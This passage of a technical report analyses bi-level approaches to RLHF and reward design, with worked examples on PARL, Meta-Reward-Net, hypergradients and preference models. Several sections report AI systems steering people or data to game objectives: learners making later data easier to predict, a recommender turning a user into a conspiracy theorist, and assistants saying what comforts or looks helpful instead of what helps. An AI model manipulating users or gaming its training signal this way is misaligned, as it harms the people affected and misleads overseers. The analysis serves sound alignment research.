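| Full derivative | 0.17 | 46% | 54% | 0.4% | 0.54 |

Most of the improvement over the single fit comes from labelling new answers and taking small steps. Adding the sampling term makes people's choices more predictable, which is what the upper objective measures, but here it makes the answers slightly worse. The derivative can be correct even if a designer shouldn't want predictable choices.

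The full derivative also does not replace fresh labels. Its sampling term contains ℓ_x, the log-probability of a person's choice, so estimating that term on the current policy's pairs requires labels for those pairs. A developer can collect fresh labels without differentiating through the sampling, but differentiating through the sampling without fresh labels would require some substitute for them.

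Yang and colleagues derived the same two terms and compared an algorithm that uses both with one that, like Christiano and colleagues' method, alternates between policy training and reward fitting. The algorithm with both terms had the higher average score on all six tasks (three Atari games and three simulated robots), with five runs per task and 3,000 labelled pairs per run. On the Atari game BeamRider, it scored about 8,460, against 6,120 for the alternating algorithm, although its results varied widely between runs. An agent trained on the true reward scored 9,780.

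But the full version's reward model predicted only about 54% of preferences on BeamRider correctly, compared with about 85% for the alternating method. Yang and colleagues suggest that the sampling term explores rewards that lead to better policies but match preferences less well. Since the upper level is supposed to predict preferences, the higher scores are weak evidence that the method succeeded by solving the bi-level problem as written.

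### The robot experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues tested their algorithm, A-PARL, on three simulated robot tasks. In Walker, a two-legged robot has to move forward quickly without falling. In DoorOpen and ButtonPress, a robot arm has to open a door or press a button whose position changes between attempts.

Simulated teachers compared the trajectories in place of people. They preferred the trajectory with the higher true reward, but the researchers added random choices, mistakes and a tendency to give more weight to the end of a trajectory. The researchers also used the true reward to measure how good each policy was.

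PARL compares its algorithm, A-PARL, with two earlier methods for learning from preferences. PEBBLE lets the agent explore before it receives any labels, and recalculates the rewards of stored experience whenever the reward model changes. SURF builds on PEBBLE by creating altered copies of the labelled data and having the reward model label more pairs.

A-PARL needed up to 63% fewer samples, averaged over five runs, and came close to an agent trained on the true reward. After 500,000 steps on DoorOpen, the A-PARL agent opened the door, while the PEBBLE agent got stuck.

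The comparison with SURF is less informative than the one with PEBBLE because Chakraborty and colleagues limited the extra data that SURF could create. They considered this fairer, but acknowledge that more or better extra data could improve SURF's results significantly. The main comparison covers only three tasks, although their appendix describes a fourth, Cheetah.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the sampling term. The theoretical analysis assumes exact access to all the derivatives in the formula, including the second derivatives. According to the appendix, the experiments used standard software libraries for differentiating through a learning process, along with "first-order approximate algorithms" that reduce the computation. These approximations avoid some or all of the second derivatives, so the experiments did not test the exact derivative from the theory.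 Running A-PARL with and without the sampling term, and keeping everything else the same, would measure the term's effect more directly.

The experiments can show little about language models. A robot policy for one of these tasks is a small network, but a language model can have billions of parameters, so the second derivatives take far more computation. The lower level in PARL also has no KL penalty to keep the policy near a reference model. Each simulated teacher bases its choices on a single true reward, even when mistakes are added. Real people disagree, and nobody can look up the true reward of an answer to check the result.

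### Meta-Reward-Net

Chakraborty and colleagues describe PARL as, to the best of their knowledge, the first formulation of RLHF as a bi-level problem. Two years earlier, in *Meta-Reward-Net*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2022) had described their method as the first to use bi-level optimisation in reinforcement learning from preferences. The PARL paper does not cite *Meta-Reward-Net*.

Meta-Reward-Net also adjusts a reward by looking at what an agent learns from it. Its lower level trains a policy together with a Q-function, which estimates the long-run reward that follows from taking a given action in a given state. If the reward model is good, the Q-function learned from it should give higher values to the clips that people prefer. The upper level therefore predicts people's choices with the Q-function:

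P(clip 0 over clip 1) = σ( Q(s₀, a₀) − Q(s₁, a₁) )

where s₀, a₀ and s₁, a₁ are the first state and action of each clip. The upper level adjusts the reward to make these predictions match the recorded choices.

Solving the lower level completely before each adjustment to the reward would take too long. Liu and colleagues instead copy the Q-function and update the copy once using the current reward. They measure how well the copy predicts the recorded choices, then differentiate back through that update to find how the reward should change.

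If the Q-function is a simple table, this calculation is short. One update with learning rate α changes the entry for a state and action to

Q_new = Q − 2α·(Q − r − γV)

where r is the reward and V is the estimated value of the next state. Raising r by 1 raises Q_new by 2α. With α = 0.05, the effect of the reward on the preference loss is therefore 0.1 times the effect of the Q-value on it. The method discards the copy, changes the reward and then updates the real Q-function with the new reward.

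Meta-Reward-Net's derivative passes through what the agent learns from the reward, but the clips and their labels come from a stored dataset, so the derivative has no sampling term. It accounts for the reward's effect on the Q-function but not on which clips people will see. PARL includes the effect on clips in the upper objective.

Meta-Reward-Net keeps ordinary reward fitting as a second training signal. Liu and colleagues argue that it needs both signals, because ordinary fitting keeps the reward consistent with people's choices while the upper level helps the agent learn from that reward.

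The experiments tested the method on nine simulated robot tasks with ten runs each, using a simulated teacher that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With few labels, the method beat PEBBLE and SURF, in some tasks with only 100 comparisons. On Walker and DoorOpen, the three methods performed more similarly as the number of labels increased from 100 to 2,000. This suggests that the method helps mainly when labels are scarce.

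So learning a reward from preferences with two levels predates PARL, which added an upper objective in which the preference pairs themselves depend on the reward. Yang and colleagues use the same objective, and *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) extends it to policies with a safety budget. In this extension, the upper level fits two models to people's preferences, one for reward and one for safety costs. The lower level finds the policy with the highest learned reward among those whose expected safety cost stays within the budget, and the upper level evaluates both models on that policy's behaviour.

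## What does the formulation assume about the human or designer?

Shen and colleagues describe the leader's goal in RLHF as finding a reward whose optimal policy behaves as the leader wants. The PARL objective measures only how well the reward model predicts people's choices between the policy's own answers. Using this objective assumes that the reward that best predicts these choices also produces the policy people want. This can be false even when the reward model is flexible enough to match people's preferences exactly.

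### When better prediction means worse answers

The following calculation is original to this report. A language model can give a good answer or a bad one, and people choose the good one in 90% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the true reward gap is then log 9, or about 2.20. The reference model gives each answer half the time, and β = 1. For a reward gap of g, the induced policy therefore gives the good answer with probability p = σ(g), which is 0.9 at the true gap.

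For each comparison, a person sees two independent draws from this policy. (*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) also uses independent draws in its version of the bi-level loss.) The two draws are often the same answer. The reward model then has to predict 50% for each, whatever its parameters, and the comparison costs log 2, about 0.693. The draws differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the preference loss is

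L(g) = [p² + (1 − p)²]·log 2 + 2p(1 − p)·[ −0.9·log σ(g) − 0.1·log σ(−g) ]

| Reward gap | Good answer appears | Draws differ | Loss when draws differ | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 (true) | 90% | 18% | 0.325 | 0.627 |
| 1.10 | 75% | 37% | 0.397 | 0.582 |

The total loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.10. The reward model predicts real choices less well there than at the true gap. But the policy also gives more bad answers there, so more comparisons are between a good answer and a bad one. These are much easier to predict than choices between identical answers, which are random. A designer who minimised this loss would replace a correct reward with one that makes bad answers two and a half times as common.

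Ordinary fitting finds the correct reward in this example. If the share of differing pairs is fixed, only the last bracket depends on g, and it is lowest at 2.20. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proves more generally that if choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, minimising the preference loss on a fixed distribution of comparisons recovers the true reward. Iterative RLHF would also settle at 2.20, because every refit gives 2.20 whatever mix of answers the last policy produced. The error therefore comes entirely from the sampling term that PARL adds to the derivative.

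### Learning and steering

Researchers have described this problem in a more general form. *Performative prediction* is the study of predictors that change the data on which they are judged, such as a traffic forecast that makes drivers choose another road. Let D(θ) be the data that result from deploying a model θ, and let φ be the model in use before. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) splits the new model's loss into two parts:

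Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [ Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ)) ]

The first part is the new model's loss on the old data, which a designer can reduce by learning. The second is the change in loss from moving to new data, which a designer can reduce by steering people or systems towards whatever is easy to predict. In the two-answer example, moving from a gap of 2.20 to 1.10 raises the loss on the old pairs by 0.013, but steering lowers the loss by 0.058.

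*Performative Power* (2022) likewise argues that a firm that optimises the accuracy of its predictions after deployment can push its users towards more predictable behaviour. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) shows that accuracy and social welfare can conflict when predictions affect what people do. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) treats iterative RLHF as a form of performative prediction.

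Whether a learner exploits such an opportunity depends on how it is trained. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests this with a program that repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both numbers average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying in the next round and becomes trivial to predict. Programs trained by ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that trained several programs at once and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Programs could then end up making the false prediction, although the measure of performance was the same. The outer loop compared programs by their later losses, so it could favor those that made their later data easier to predict.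 The full derivative in PARL likewise includes the effect of a reward on later data.

### Can a different upper objective fix this?

The simplest fix is to drop identical pairs, since comparing two copies of an answer gives no information. With two answers, this removes the bias completely, because only one kind of pair remains and its loss is lowest at the true gap.

The bias can return when there are three answers. Suppose their true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, again with a uniform reference model and β = 1. People prefer the best answer to the middle one in 73% of comparisons, the middle one to the worst in 73%, and the best to the worst in 88%. The table shows what happens if the designer lowers only the middle reward and counts only pairs of different answers.

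| Middle reward | Best | Middle | Worst | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 0.529 |
| 0.5 | 74% | 16% | 10% | 0.522 |
| −3 | 88% | 0.6% | 12% | 0.424 |

People's choices are hardest to predict when the middle answer is involved, so the loss falls as that answer becomes rarer. A designer who started from the true reward and took small steps would stop with the middle reward near 0.6, because lowering it further raises the loss slightly before the loss falls again. If the middle reward kept falling, the loss would approach 0.365, which is the loss from predicting choices between the best and worst answers alone. The average quality of the answers happens to rise in this example, but the worst answer also becomes more common, and a middle reward of −3 wrongly ranks the middle answer below the worst one.

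Long answers from a language model are rarely identical, so dropping exact copies would make little difference. A pair of nearly equivalent answers would still have a loss of about log 2, so the loss would still favour policies that produce fewer such pairs. Developers could instead subtract the part of the loss that even a perfect reward model would incur, which would give the true reward a loss of zero, the lowest possible. But they would need repeated labels on each pair to estimate how uncertain people's choices are.

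A more direct fix is to measure what people want from the policy's answers. Chakraborty and colleagues' general formulation allows this. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) draws a similar distinction between forecasting outcomes and steering people towards better ones, and considers a loss that falls when outcomes improve.

In the two-answer example, the upper objective could be the average true reward minus the same KL penalty used to train the policy. Its value is 1.61 at the correct reward's gap of 2.20 and 1.52 at a gap of 1.10, so the designer would keep the correct reward. Without the penalty in the upper objective, a larger gap would always score higher, and the policy would approach giving the good answer every time as the gap grew. The designer therefore has to decide whether staying near the reference model matters for its own sake or only as protection against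 errors in the reward.

This repair needs a standard that stays fixed while the policy changes. One option is to compare the policy's answers with a fixed baseline answer. If the baseline is the bad answer and ties count as half a win, the policy wins 86% of comparisons at the true gap and 80% at 1.10. Comparing two answers from the same policy doesn't work, because each is equally likely to win and the average win rate is always 50%. People could also rate answers on a common scale, or developers could check whether the answers solved a task. Whichever standard is used, somebody has to evaluate answers from the current policy. If developers train another model to do this, they need to check that model too.

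### Can people judge the outputs?

Measuring the objective directly assumes that people can tell which outputs are better. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a health assistant that learns to say what patients find comforting in the moment, when something else would help them more over time. The patients' ratings may be sincere and still measure the wrong thing. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions a simpler case in which longer answers look more helpful than they are.

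*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared people's choices with a known task reward in two datasets where a simulated robot hand handles a pen. The choices contradicted the reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other. Random guessing would contradict it about 50% of the time, so the people in the first dataset may have been judging something other than what the reward measured. In a separate test with a simulated four-legged robot, random errors were added to the labels, and every preference-based method performed worse as the error rate approached 50%.

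Random errors do less harm when they are rare. If people intend to choose the good answer 90% of the time but 10% of the labels are flipped at random, the good answer wins 82% of comparisons and the fitted reward gap falls from 2.20 to 1.52. The ranking is still right, and developers can make up for the smaller gap by lowering β. With 40% of labels flipped, the gap is only 0.32. With 60% flipped, it is −0.32, and the policy learns to prefer the bad answer.

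Estimates of the error rate in real preference data vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as errors, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, all public datasets for training reward models. The paper notes that preference data have no objective right answer, so these figures may count some honest disagreement as error.

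One advantage of the bi-level view is that developers can use a slower, more careful evaluation at the upper level, such as asking a doctor to review a sample of answers or checking on patients a month later. The reward must be quick to compute because it is used to score every answer during training, but the upper objective is only used to evaluate the resulting policies. The slower evaluation helps only if the sample contains the cases that matter, and if developers wait a month between adjustments to the reward, they have time for only a few.

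Most experiments on bi-level methods simulate the person, so they don't test what the formulation assumes about real people. In *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026), for example, a program labels 500 comparisons by choosing whichever clip has the higher true return.

### Treating the designer's reward as evidence

The bi-level view takes the designer's objective as given and searches for a reward that serves it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) studies the reverse problem, in which the designer has already written a reward and the agent has to infer what the designer actually wanted. The agent knows the environment the designer had in mind and the set of rewards the designer could have chosen. It also needs a model of the behaviour that each reward would have produced in that environment.

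The agent can infer from the designer's chosen reward which objectives would make it a sensible choice. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that this inference assumes the designer has approximately solved the reward design problem of Singh and colleagues. That is, the designer is more likely to choose a reward if it leads to behaviour the designer values in the training environment.

Suppose a designer trains a delivery robot in a yard with flower beds and no ponds. The reward gives 1 for each parcel and subtracts 1 for each step on a flower bed. If the designer did not care about flowers, this penalty would only cause needless detours, so its presence is evidence that flowers matter. The reward contains no evidence about ponds, because it would have been a good choice for this yard whether ponds are harmless or destroy the robot. A robot that meets a pond later should stay uncertain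 about whether it is dangerous, and a cautious planner would go around it.

In a bi-level problem, the designer would judge the reward by the robot's behaviour in the yard, where the reward works perfectly. That result gives the robot no evidence that the reward should account for ponds. The designer can add ponds to the training environment, but only after thinking of them.

Inverse reward design also helps explain rewards that make up for an agent's weaknesses. In Sorg's fishing world, the best reward for some short-lived agents punishes eating fish, although the designer values fish most. Someone who read this reward as the designer's wishes would wrongly conclude that the designer doesn't want the agent to eat fish. An agent that knew its own learning limits could work out why the penalty was useful, but it could infer the wrong thing if it had a poor model of its own learning or of how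 the designer chose the reward.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the true reward as unknown and the written reward as an approximation of it. It assumes that, for a given true reward, the approximation does not depend on the environment. Bi-level design deliberately violates this assumption, because the designer tunes the reward by observing the policy it produces in a particular environment.

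### One reward for many people

Standard RLHF pools everyone's comparisons and fits one score to each answer. This works if people want roughly the same thing and disagree mainly because of random errors. But people also disagree because they want different things. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too long. The textbook also cites a 2023 survey of RLHF's limitations, in which Casper and colleagues warned that feedback can reflect unresolved disagreements about values, with no single stable preference behind it.

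*Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a study of 1,500 people from 75 countries, as evidence that preferences about AI answers depend on the person and the context. Readers can't tell from the labels alone whose preferences a reward model has learned. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that the developers of major models have almost stopped describing their annotators since 2022.

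Suppose 70% of users always want answer A and 30% always want answer B, and the model cannot tell them apart. The pooled comparisons give a reward gap of 0.85. With β = 1 and a uniform reference model, the induced policy gives A 70% of the time, and users get the answer they want 58% of the time on average. Always giving A would raise the average to 70%, but the minority would never get the answer they want. Giving each answer half the time would treat the groups equally but lower the average to 50%.

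A defender of the bi-level view can reply that the upper objective is the natural place to settle this. It can measure the average result across users or, as in the MaxMin-RLHF method, the result for the worst-off group. The reward can also depend on information about the user, so that each group gets its own answer. The formulation allows any of these choices, but someone still has to make one. *Hidden Consensus* argues that even methods designed for diverse preferences can reduce several acceptable answers to a single target.

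### Do choices follow the Bradley-Terry model?

If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the best-fitting reward does not depend on how often people compare each answer, as long as the comparisons cover all of them. This is convenient for bi-level design because, without this property, changing the policy changes the best-fitting reward.

*Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) proves that, in general, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward depends on the distribution of answers. In the earlier example of circular preferences, two thirds of people prefer answer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. If people compare only answers 1 and 2, the best fit puts answer 1 ahead by log 2, or 0.69. If almost every comparison involves answer 3, the best fit puts 2 ahead of 3 by 0.69 and 3 ahead of 1 by 0.69, so it puts 2 ahead of 1 by 1.39, although most people prefer answer 1.

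Preferences can cause problems even when they are not circular. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a training method that uses the probabilities of people's choices without assuming Bradley-Terry. The paper shows that, for some preferences with a clear order from best to worst, IPO can rank the best answer anywhere except last, depending on the sampling distribution. If preferences get stronger as answers get further apart in the order, as they do under Bradley-Terry, IPO always ranks the answers correctly.

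Even then, the trained policy depends on which answers people are shown. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, showing people more of the higher-ranked answers makes the policy concentrate more heavily on them. When the policy also supplies the answers for the next round, aggressive updates can make it oscillate if preferences are circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), or collapse onto very few answers if preferences are strongly ordered.

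One alternative is to replace the reward model with a preference model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses one that compares two answers and predicts which one people will choose. Such a model can represent circular preferences, and an ideal one would not depend on the policy that supplied the answers, though a real one still makes larger errors on pairs that were rare in its training data. The lower level also has to change, because single answers no longer have rewards to maximise. It instead searches for a mixture of answers that no other policy can beat on average.

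Algorithms for the bi-level problem do not always need the Bradley-Terry model to be correct. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its analysis works without a correct preference model. The analysis covers how quickly an algorithm approaches a point where the derivative of the upper objective is nearly zero, and people may still dislike the policy at that point.

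### Do people have stable preferences?

The formulation also assumes that people have a preference to report. Psychologists and survey researchers have long found that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form one from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in two datasets where people rated chatbot answers or the harmfulness of prompts on scales of about 100 points.

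PRISM contains 683 cases in which the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these cases. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, the second dataset, people rated differently worded prompts with the same meaning. The scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases and by 16 to 30 points in another 12%. One person rated two versions of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

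Inconsistency might average out if it were random, but in PluriHarms it was related to raters' views. More consistent raters scored prompts as about 13 points more harmful than less consistent raters did. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't establish that the consistent raters were right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

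The evidence also has limits as a criticism of RLHF. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes a more direct task than answering a question about abstract preferences. They think many comparisons between answers that clearly differ in quality reflect stable preferences. For other cases, developers could estimate each person's reliability by repeating a small share of the questions. A statistical model can then give less weight to unreliable answers, but it cannot recover a preference that the person never had.

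### When the policy changes what people want

The derivation of PARL's two derivative terms assumed that the way people label a given pair does not depend on the reward. This is false if the induced policy can influence people. Let h_x be the probability of a person's label for a given pair when that person has been using the policy trained on r_x. The same product rule then gives three terms:

∇G(x) = E[ ∇ℓ_x ] + E[ ℓ_x · ∇log ρ_x ] + E[ ℓ_x · ∇log h_x ]

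The last term changes the reward so that people's choices become easier to predict, even for the same pair of answers. Krueger and colleagues make a similar distinction for news recommenders, which can improve their predictions by attracting different users or by changing the interests of existing users. They note that leaving an effect out of the learning process can keep a system from learning to manipulate people. A designer might therefore prefer to leave out the last term, even though this would make the derivative of the full objective incorrect.

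Influencing people can also raise the upper objective when it measures their satisfaction directly. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a recommender that can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially hates the idea, so the first conspiracy video has a reward of −100. Watching it changes his preferences, so each later one has a reward of 100. Over any period of more than two steps, the policy with the highest total reward always shows him conspiracy videos.

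Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would prevent this, but it causes a different problem. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences, the best policy shows him conspiracy videos forever. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about a therapy chatbot. If it optimises for what a patient wants at the start, it may encourage unhealthy thoughts that the patient would later have questioned.

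Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define alignment when preferences change. Each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the best policy often does nothing. They don't conclude that the problem is hopeless, because people help one another through changes of mind without a complete theory of how to do it.

Fixed preferences are a reasonable approximation for some forms of RLHF. A paid labeller's preferences probably won't change much from comparing a few hundred isolated answers. The approximation is weaker when the feedback comes from people who use a system every day, as with the thumbs-up ratings in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

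### Can any reward produce the wanted behaviour?

Even a designer with a perfect objective needs a reward that can induce the policy they want, and sometimes none exists. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. The designer's task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each kind, Abel and colleagues prove that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

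Suppose a guard robot can patrol or rest in the morning, and again in the evening. The designer accepts any policy that rests at most once a day, and wants a reward that makes the three acceptable policies equally good. Patrolling twice must be as good as resting only in the morning, so the two actions must earn the same in the morning. It must also be as good as resting only in the evening, so they must earn the same in the evening. Resting twice is then just as good, so no Markov reward can make the three acceptable policies optimal without making resting twice optimal too.

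*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses another example from the same paper, in which two policies differ only in a state that neither reaches. Every reward function gives them the same reward, so none can make one policy better than the other. A designer who cares how a robot would behave in a fire faces this problem if training never includes a fire.

These limits are often easy to get around. The designer can add a record of whether the robot has already rested to its state, and can start some training runs with a fire. The designer can also relax the demand for indifference among acceptable policies. A reward of 1 for each patrol gives the guard robot a total of 2 for patrolling twice, 1 for either single rest and 0 for resting twice, so every acceptable policy earns more than the bad one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a reward with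 several numbers can always pick out a set of policies, provided that the policies do not choose actions at random. Abel and colleagues give efficient algorithms that find a suitable Markov reward or determine that none exists.

When a language model gives one complete answer to each prompt, the designer is limited instead by which rewards the reward model can represent. With a KL penalty, the reward β·log(π/π_ref) induces any wanted policy π that gives positive probability to the same answers as the reference model, so in principle a flexible enough reward can produce almost any policy. But in the earlier example with answers of one, two and ten paragraphs, the reward could only be x points per paragraph. People liked the two-paragraph answer best, but no value of x makes the policy give it more than 58% of the time. A higher x favours it over the one-paragraph answer, but soon favours the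 ten-paragraph answer even more.

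## How is a reward adjusted when its effect passes through a whole training run?

After choosing an upper objective, a designer still needs to know which way to change the reward. The hypergradient gives this direction. It is the derivative of the upper objective with respect to the reward parameters, including the effect that passes through the induced policy. One way to estimate it is to move each parameter slightly up and then slightly down, train a new policy each time, and compare the resulting values of the upper objective. This takes two training runs per parameter, so a single adjustment to a reward model with a million parameters would take two million runs. Several methods estimate the hypergradient with much less training.

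### A hypergradient by hand

A one-step problem with a KL penalty needs no training runs, because its lower level has an exact solution. Suppose a language model can give answers A, B and C, whose true values are 1, 0.4 and 0. Their current rewards are 1, 1.5 and 0, so the reward wrongly ranks B above A. The reference model gives all three equally often, and β = 1. The induced policy then gives A 33% of the time, B 55% and C 12%. The upper objective F is the average true value of an answer, which is 0.550 under this policy.

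If the designer raises B's reward slightly, B becomes more common, and A and C become rarer in proportion to their current probabilities. In general, when the reward of answer b rises, the probability of answer a changes at the rate

∂π(a)/∂r(b) = π(a)·( 1[a = b] − π(b) ) / β

where 1[a = b] is 1 if a and b are the same answer and 0 otherwise. Multiplying these changes by the true values u(a) and adding them up gives the hypergradient:

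∂F/∂r(b) = π(b)·( u(b) − F ) / β

Raising an answer's reward therefore helps if the answer is better than the policy's current average. The table shows one step of size 1 in this direction.

| Answer | True value | Reward | Probability | Hypergradient | New reward | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 33% | 0.149 | 1.149 | 38% |
| B | 0.4 | 1.5 | 55% | −0.082 | 1.418 | 50% |
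| C | 0 | 0 | 12% | −0.067 | −0.067 | 11% |

The step raises F to about 0.585. It lowers B's reward because B's value of 0.4 is below the current average. If the policy chose C most of the time, the average would be below 0.4 and the same formula would raise B's reward. C's reward had matched C's true value exactly, and the step moves it away from that value. The hypergradient improves the policy, but it does not necessarily make the reward a better estimate of the true values.

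### Implicit differentiation

Most lower-level problems have no explicit formula for the best policy. Implicit differentiation uses the condition that the best policy satisfies to calculate how that policy changes with the reward.

Take two answers, A and B, with a reward gap of x and a reference model that gives each half the time. If the policy gives A with probability p, the lower-level objective is, apart from a constant,

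x·p − β·[ p·log p + (1 − p)·log(1 − p) ]

At the best p, the slope of this objective is zero:

x − β·log( p/(1 − p) ) = 0

This has to remain true when x changes, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to x must also be zero:

1 − [ β/(p(1 − p)) ]·dp/dx = 0, and therefore dp/dx = p(1 − p)/β

At p = 0.9 and β = 1, raising the gap by 0.1 raises p by about 0.009. By the chain rule, the effect of x on the upper objective F is dp/dx times the effect of p on F, plus any direct effect of x.

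PARL, the framework of Chakraborty and colleagues, does the same for a policy with many parameters θ. Let J(x, θ) be the expected return under the reward r_x, and let θ*(x) be the best policy parameters. The steps are:

1. At the best policy, ∇_θ J(x, θ*(x)) = 0.
2. Differentiating this with respect to x gives ∇²_xθ J + ∇_x θ* · ∇²_θθ J = 0, so ∇_x θ* = −∇²_xθ J · (∇²_θθ J)⁻¹.
3. By the chain rule, ∇_x log π(a|s) = ∇_x θ* · ∇_θ log π(a|s).

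The result of step 3 goes into the sampling term, the part of PARL's derivative that accounts for the reward's effect on which outputs people compare. In step 2, the mixed derivative ∇²_xθ J measures how a change in the reward changes the slope of the policy's objective. The Hessian ∇²_θθ J, a matrix of second derivatives, measures how sharply the objective curves around the best policy. The same change in slope moves the policy further when the objective curves less. In the two-answer example, the change in slope is 1 and the curvature is −11.1, which gives the response of 0.09.

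The algorithm cannot find θ*(x) exactly, so it takes K steps of ordinary policy training and uses the result instead. It then changes the reward once and repeats.

### A missing term in the Hessian

The paper also gives formulas for estimating these derivatives from trajectories. Let r_h be the reward at step h. Write S_h for the sum of ∇_θ log π(a_j|s_j) over the steps j up to h, and H_h for the corresponding sum of second derivatives. The formulas for the gradient and the mixed derivative are

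∇_θ J = E[ Σ γʰ·r_h·S_h ] and ∇²_xθ J = E[ Σ γʰ·∇_x r_h·S_hᵀ ]

with each sum running over the steps h of a trajectory. For the Hessian, the paper prints E[ Σ γʰ·r_h·H_h ]. This appears to be incomplete. Changing θ changes S_h, but it also changes how likely each trajectory is, and the printed formula includes only the first effect. Differentiating the paper's own formula for the gradient gives

∇²_θθ J = E[ Σ γʰ·r_h·( H_h + S_h·S_hᵀ ) ]

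A policy with a single parameter confirms this. Suppose it gives answer A, with reward 1, with probability p = σ(θ), and otherwise gives answer B, with reward 0. The expected return is then p, and its second derivative with respect to θ is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is 0.094 at p = 0.25. The printed formula gives −p²(1 − p), or −0.047, which has the wrong sign. Adding the missing term, p(1 − p)², or 0.141, gives the correct value.

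A program that followed the printed formula would therefore miscalculate how the policy responds to the reward.

### When implicit differentiation works

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the average squared hypergradient over T reward updates falls in proportion to 1/T. The proof assumes that the derivatives are exact, that the reward, the policy and the upper objective change smoothly with their parameters, and that the lower level has a single best θ.

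The lower-level objective must also meet two further conditions. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition requires the squared gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of the policy's shortfall from the best return, so the gradient can't be close to zero when the policy is far from optimal. The eigenvalues of the Hessian must also stay away from zero, or step 2 would divide by something close to zero.

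Even the one-parameter policy above fails these conditions. Its second derivative is 0 at p = 0.5, and it has no best θ, because raising θ always brings p closer to 1. Yang and colleagues point out more generally that reinforcement learning problems are non-convex even with regularisation, and that researchers have established only a weaker PL condition whose constant is not uniform.

Their own method uses a particular regularisation to avoid the Hessian. Suppose the lower level adds τ times the policy's entropy to the reward at each step, which encourages the policy to spread its choices. The best policy then chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)/τ), where Q* is the best long-run reward available after that action. Differentiating gives

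∇_x π*(a|s) = π*(a|s)·[ ∇_x Q*(s, a) − ∇_x V*(s) ] / τ

where V*(s) is the best long-run reward from state s. This extends the three-answer formula to problems with many steps. A change in the reward makes an action more likely if it raises that action's long-run reward by more than the average for the state.

Suppose a change in x adds 1 to a reward that an agent always collects three steps after turning left and never after turning right. With γ = 0.9, this raises the long-run reward of turning left by 0.73. If the agent currently turns each way half the time, the state's average rises by 0.36. With τ = 1, the probability of turning left then rises at a rate of 0.5 × (0.73 − 0.36), or about 0.18.

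The quantity ∇_x V* is the discounted sum of ∇_x r along the policy's path, so an algorithm can estimate it like an ordinary return. The algorithm still needs a nearly optimal policy for the current reward. When the transition probabilities are known, Yang and colleagues show that a fixed number of inner steps per reward update is enough, because each update starts from the previous update's estimates.

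### Penalty methods

Shen and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025, take another route. They allow the policy to fall short of the best response to the reward, but charge for the shortfall. Let J_x(π) now be the lower-level objective under r_x, including any regularisation. The shortfall is

gap(x, π) = max over π′ of J_x(π′) − J_x(π)

This is never negative, and it is zero only when π is a best policy. The algorithm then chooses the reward and the policy together to maximise

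F(x, π) − λ·gap(x, π)

where λ is the penalty weight. (The paper writes this as a minimisation.)

A larger λ brings the solution closer to the original problem. Suppose F always lies between 0 and 1. If the solution had a gap of more than 1/λ, the penalty would be more than 1, which is more than any choice of policy could add to F. Switching to a best policy for the same reward would then give a better solution, so the gap must be at most 1/λ. With λ = 100, the policy falls at most 0.01 short of the best return.

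The example with answers A, B and C shows how this replaces the hypergradient. For fixed rewards, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is the one that training would produce on the reward r + u/λ. It is the induced policy, nudged slightly towards what the designer values. Call it π_λ. The derivative of the penalised objective with respect to the reward of answer b is then

λ·[ π_λ(b) − π*(b) ]

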